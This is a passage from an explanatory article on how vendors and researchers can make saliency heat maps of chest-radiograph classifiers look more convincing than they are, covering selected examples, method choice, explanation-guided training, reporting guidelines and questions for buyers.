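| DenseNet-121, pleural thickening in Hanoi | 5.3% | 1 in 45 million | 113 |

The Hanoi collection has 169 radiographs with pleural thickening, so a method with a hit rate of only 5.3% still produces about nine maps that hit the thickening. A brochure could show six of them even though the method almost always misses.

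Someone could also choose examples that make a model look worse than it is. To collect six misses by DenseNet-121, they would have to look through about 14 of the Stanford findings.

Random examples are better, but six are too few, because six hits out of six would still be compatible with a true hit rate of 54%. With 100 random findings, the uncertainty is about ten percentage points either way.

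The hit rate also depends on which cases the examples come from. Across all 827 findings that radiologists had outlined at Stanford, DenseNet-121's hit rate was 54.1%, but among those it had correctly flagged, it was 68.7%. A paper that shows maps only for correct predictions gets the higher rate without improving anything. Showing only enlarged hearts is an even easier way to make the maps look good. At the NIH, there is about an 80% chance that six randomly chosen maps of enlarged hearts would all hit, so a vendor could truthfully call such examples random.

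Examples drawn only from diseased patients also leave out false alarms, where a convincing map does the most harm. DenseNet-121's maps were about as concentrated on the chest for false alarms as for correct detections, so a vendor could probably find many convincing maps of diseases that the patients didn't have.

Chapagai and colleagues chose their main example by a rule. Among the correct flags with a radiologist's box, they took the one whose map had a concentration on the chest closest to the median for all correct flags at the NIH. The map may not be typical in every way, but they didn't choose it for its appearance.

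### Choosing the method after seeing the maps

A claimant can also choose among different maps for the same patient. This is especially easy with vision transformers, where "Grad-CAM" can mean many different calculations. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* counts six places in each layer of a standard transformer where the software could take its feature maps, and two ways to weight the gradients. ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, so there are 144 possible maps for the same image and prediction.

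The maps can look very different. For the paper's example, a photograph of a dog, some maps highlight the dog, some highlight its surroundings, and some look almost like a negative of the expected map. Maps from the middle layers often look more plausible than maps from the last layer. Someone who tries several settings and keeps the most sensible-looking map has selected for plausibility, perhaps without noticing.

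A rough calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose a vendor runs five saliency methods on every image, each with the transformer's hit rate of 38.1%, and shows whichever map looks best. If the methods missed independently of one another, at least one would hit in

1 − 0.619⁵ ≈ 0.91

or 91% of cases. Real methods share many of their misses, so the true gain would be smaller, but the vendor could still advertise a much better hit rate than any of the five methods has.

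Readers usually can't tell whether this happened. The same audit examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to transformers. Only 26 justified the adaptation or cited work that did, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. These figures show that researchers can publish such maps without saying exactly how they made them, but most of the papers come from general computer vision, so the figures don't directly describe medical product files.

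The choice of method can also hide a shortcut. The MICCAI Educational Challenge tutorial trained a small network on children's chest radiographs with a bright square added to one corner, top left for pneumonia and bottom right for normal. The network classified every marked test image correctly, but its accuracy fell to 67.1% on images without the squares, where calling every image pneumonia would have scored about 62%. The table shows how much of the heat fell on the square in one marked image of pneumonia.

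| Method | Share of the heat on the square |
|---|---|
| Hiding patches one at a time | 100% |
| Integrated Gradients | 57% |
| SmoothGrad | 27% |
| Gradient map | 26% |
| Grad-CAM | 2% |

The square covers 1.6% of the image, and Grad-CAM gave it hardly more than 1.6% of the heat. Yet when the tutorial greyed out the two corners, the predicted probability of pneumonia fell from almost 100% to 40%.

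This example uses one image and a teaching network, so the percentages won't apply to a commercial product. But Grad-CAM is the usual choice in medical imaging, and a developer who chose it for that reason would have published a map that hid the shortcut. Display settings, such as the cut-off for faint heat, can also hide a shortcut.

### Training the model to produce good maps

Some developers now make the map part of the training. Explanation-guided training adds a penalty for heat in the wrong place to the usual one for wrong answers:

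total penalty = penalty for wrong answers + *α* × share of the heat outside the marked boxes

The number *α* sets how heavily the map counts toward the penalty. If 40% of the heat lies inside the boxes and *α* is 1, the map adds 0.6 to the penalty.

Faruqui and Dubey (2026) tried this in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, using the radiologists' boxes from VinDr-CXR, the Hanoi collection. They trained 224 DenseNet-121 networks, each for one of seven findings, with several versions of the penalty and four values of *α*. As *α* rose, the median accuracy stayed about the same, but the average fell slightly and the results became more variable.

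With a larger *α*, the maps improved by one measure and got worse by two others. More of the total heat lay inside the boxes, but the maps touched fewer boxes and a smaller share of their hottest cells lay inside. The last result is odd because the penalty was designed to raise that share. A vendor with such results could report only the measure that improved and truthfully claim better maps.

In a second paper, *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained networks to detect 14 findings at once. A radiograph can show several findings, so the software made a separate map for each one present and compared it only with the boxes for that finding. They used 12,000 images for training and 1,500 for testing, and tried four networks with *α* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

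The table compares ordinary training (*α* = 0) with guided training. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity into one number, with 1 being perfect. Here it is pooled over all the findings.

| Network | Heat inside the boxes, *α* = 0 | *α* = 0.1 | *α* = 1 | F1 score, *α* = 0 | *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 14.0% | 55.3% | 62.5% | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.2% | 43.3% | 55.1% | 0.617 | 0.654 |
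| ViT-B/32 | 6.0% | 42.2% | 40.3% | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 9.5% | 44.6% | 57.0% | 0.683 | 0.699 |

For EfficientNet-B1, the share of heat inside the boxes more than quadrupled while the F1 score rose by 0.002. The smallest weight produced most of the improvement in the maps. The changes in F1 are hard to interpret because Faruqui and Dubey trained each version only once, and the scores of the guided versions of a single network differed by 0.02 to 0.04. The predictions were about as good as before, though a buyer comparing the old and new maps would expect a much better model.

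The higher share of heat inside the boxes is direct evidence for a vendor's claim that the maps help doctors find disease, at least in patients who have the finding. It is much weaker evidence for the claim that the network now bases its predictions on the disease. Heat on the disease is informative in an ordinary network because the network wasn't trained to put it there. After guided training, it mainly shows that the training moved the heat as intended.

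The network may really have changed. In EfficientNet-B1, as in DenseNet-121, moving the heat also changes which cells produce the score. But each cell depends on a much larger area of the image than the square it covers on the map, so a cell over the lesion can still respond to a hospital's marker nearby or to the scanner's contrast. In a vision transformer, attention layers mix information between patches many times before the last layer, so a patch on the lesion can carry information from anywhere in the image.

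Checking whether the network has changed in the way the vendor says requires a test that the training did not target, such as erasing the lesion and measuring how far the prediction falls, computing the maps with a different saliency method, or trying the network at another hospital. Neither paper reports any of these tests. Both used Grad-CAM to train the networks and to score the maps, and both worked with a single collection, so the second paper does not independently confirm the first. In the experiments by Viviano and colleagues, networks trained to keep the heat on pneumonia had better maps but did no better than chance once the shortcut stopped working.

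Faruqui and Dubey are more careful in their second paper than in their first. In the first, they conclude that guided training makes the maps more faithful, although they measured overlap with boxes rather than faithfulness. In the second, they state that better overlap does not establish faithfulness, agreement with other saliency methods or clinical validity.

Both papers applied the penalty only to images that contained the finding, and the second scored maps only for findings that were present, so the maps of false alarms are another gap. A network that has learned to produce a compact spot in a likely place might do the same for a false alarm. If so, guided training would make false reassurance worse, but the papers don't show whether this happens.

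Developers can also deliberately produce maps that hide what a model does. Heo and colleagues (2019) and *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) showed that someone can alter a model so that its maps look harmless while its accuracy stays practically the same. Both were research demonstrations, and neither is evidence that the maker of any clinical product has done this.

### Good models with unconvincing maps

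Rejecting a sound model because of its heat maps is as much a mistake as buying a poor one because of them, and patients can be worse off if the hospital ends up with a less accurate product or none. Chapagai and colleagues, for example, studied two networks, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, that ranked the NIH images almost equally well. If a hospital rejected any model whose maps had their hottest point outside the disease more than half the time, DenseNet-121 would pass on the Stanford images and ViT-B/16 would fail.

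A rule that the heat must be concentrated on the chest would do the same. Depending on the site, between 21% and 51% of the transformer's flags had maps that were less concentrated on the chest than evenly spread heat would be, compared with less than 3% of DenseNet-121's flags at every site. But the transformer's flags were nearly as reliable at two of the three sites. At the NIH, 34.3% of them were right, compared with 35.8% for DenseNet-121, and at Stanford 51.4% were right, compared with 52.9%. The gap was wider in Hanoi, where 37.0% of the transformer's flags and 43.4% of DenseNet-121's were right.

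Before blaming the transformer, the hospital could ask for maps from other methods. For this network, the concentration of the Grad-CAM maps correlated only weakly with that of the LIME and SHAP maps (0.08 to 0.22), while LIME and SHAP correlated more strongly with each other (0.51 to 0.62). Two methods can agree and both be wrong, but maps from a third method that differ from both are poor grounds for rejecting a model.

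The size of a finding can make a faithful map look bad. When oedema affects both lungs, the network may draw evidence from all over them, so a faithful map would be broad and pale. A doctor used to neat spots might take it for noise. For very small findings, Faruqui and Dubey found that the share of heat inside the boxes can be close to zero even when the map is visibly near the right structure, because the box is much smaller than a cell of the map. This typically happened with scarring and thickening of the lung lining. They therefore advise against comparing scores between findings whose boxes differ greatly in size.

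In one image of an enlarged heart, Swin-B's heat spilled onto the black bars that software had added to make the radiograph square. A buyer could reasonably suspect that the model uses a shortcut, since the shape of the original film might reveal which machine took it. The heat might instead be a side effect of how the network handles the edge of an image. Running the network again on many images with grey bars instead of black would help settle the question. If the predictions hardly change, the bars probably don't matter.

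If such a test finds nothing and the model is accurate on the hospital's own patients, the hospital can use the model with the maps switched off.

### What current guidance asks for

Guidelines for authors give readers some help. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) lists 44 items that a paper on medical imaging AI should report. Seventy-two people, including physicians, AI scientists, journal editors and statisticians, took part in both rounds of the survey behind the list. Under item 31, authors who use an explanation method should describe it, give its settings and say how they validated it in their study.

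The item doesn't specify a test or a standard, so an author could satisfy it by writing that two radiologists had looked at the maps and found them sensible. The wording is also a little awkward, because elsewhere Tejani and colleagues discourage the word "validation" as ambiguous. None of the 44 items covers how authors chose their example maps.

Other items are more useful to a sceptical reader. Under item 39, authors should analyse incorrect results and are encouraged to show misclassified cases, which would put some false alarms next to the successes. Under item 33, they should describe their tests on outside data or justify having none. But CLAIM is a guideline for reporting, and authors may answer "no" to any item if they explain why. Readers can use a completed checklist to find the information, but not to learn whether the maps passed any tests.

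Many studies don't do even this. Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed 371 cancer-imaging studies and found no validation of the explanations in nearly half. They list only ten under quantitative measures. Another 74 used a mixture of approaches, which may include some measurements. Only 65 studies shared their code, so readers usually can't recompute the maps and look at the patients the authors left out.

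Regulation has not yet filled the gap. The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout the product's life and to ensure transparency, human oversight and robustness, but Fotopoulos and colleagues mention no specific test for heat maps in their account of the Act.

A review covered more than 900 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved for sale. Of the 717 radiology devices, 33 (5%) had been tested prospectively and 56 (8%) had been tested with a human in the loop. A buyer therefore can't assume that anyone has tested how doctors use an approved product, let alone its heat maps.

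A 2026 proposal comes closer to requiring a real test. *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*, published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, describes a framework in which explanations must respond logically when the image or the model changes. Researchers already run two similar tests, one that scrambles the network's weights and one that checks whether the map changes with the prediction. The framework also assigns responsibilities to developers, vendors and hospitals. But the paper is a perspective article, and vendors can ignore the framework unless buyers ask for the results.

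### Questions to ask

The MICCAI Educational Challenge tutorial ends with a checklist that treats explanations as tools for debugging a model, not as proof that it works in the clinic. The questions below take the same approach to a paper or sales presentation. Someone who can't answer one of them may still have a good model, but should not use the maps to support that part of the claim.

| Question | Satisfactory answer |
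|---|---|
| How did you choose these examples? | At random, or by a rule fixed in advance, from a stated set of cases that includes wrong predictions. The claimant also gives the overall hit rate and the number of cases. |
| How did you make the maps, and when did you settle on the method? | With one named method, the same for every patient. The claimant fixed the layer, the class, the colour scale and the cut-off before seeing the test maps. |
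| Do the maps depend on this network? | Yes. Scrambling the weights of the network on sale changes them clearly, and so do alterations to the image that reverse the prediction. |
| Did you train the model to produce maps like these? | No. Or yes, and here are the results of a test that the training did not target. |
| What happens to the prediction when you erase the highlighted area, or a suspected shortcut such as a marker or a tube? | Figures for many images, with a comparison in which the claimant erased other areas of the same size. |
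| Can the maps reveal wrong predictions? | Yes, at a hospital that did not supply the training data, and they add to what the model's own confidence reveals. |
| Do doctors decide better with the maps than with the predictions alone? | Yes, in a study that compared the two and included wrong predictions. |
| How accurate is the model on our patients, at the threshold we would use? | Sensitivity and precision on labelled local cases. If these are good and erasing suspected shortcuts changes little, odd maps are no reason to reject the model. |
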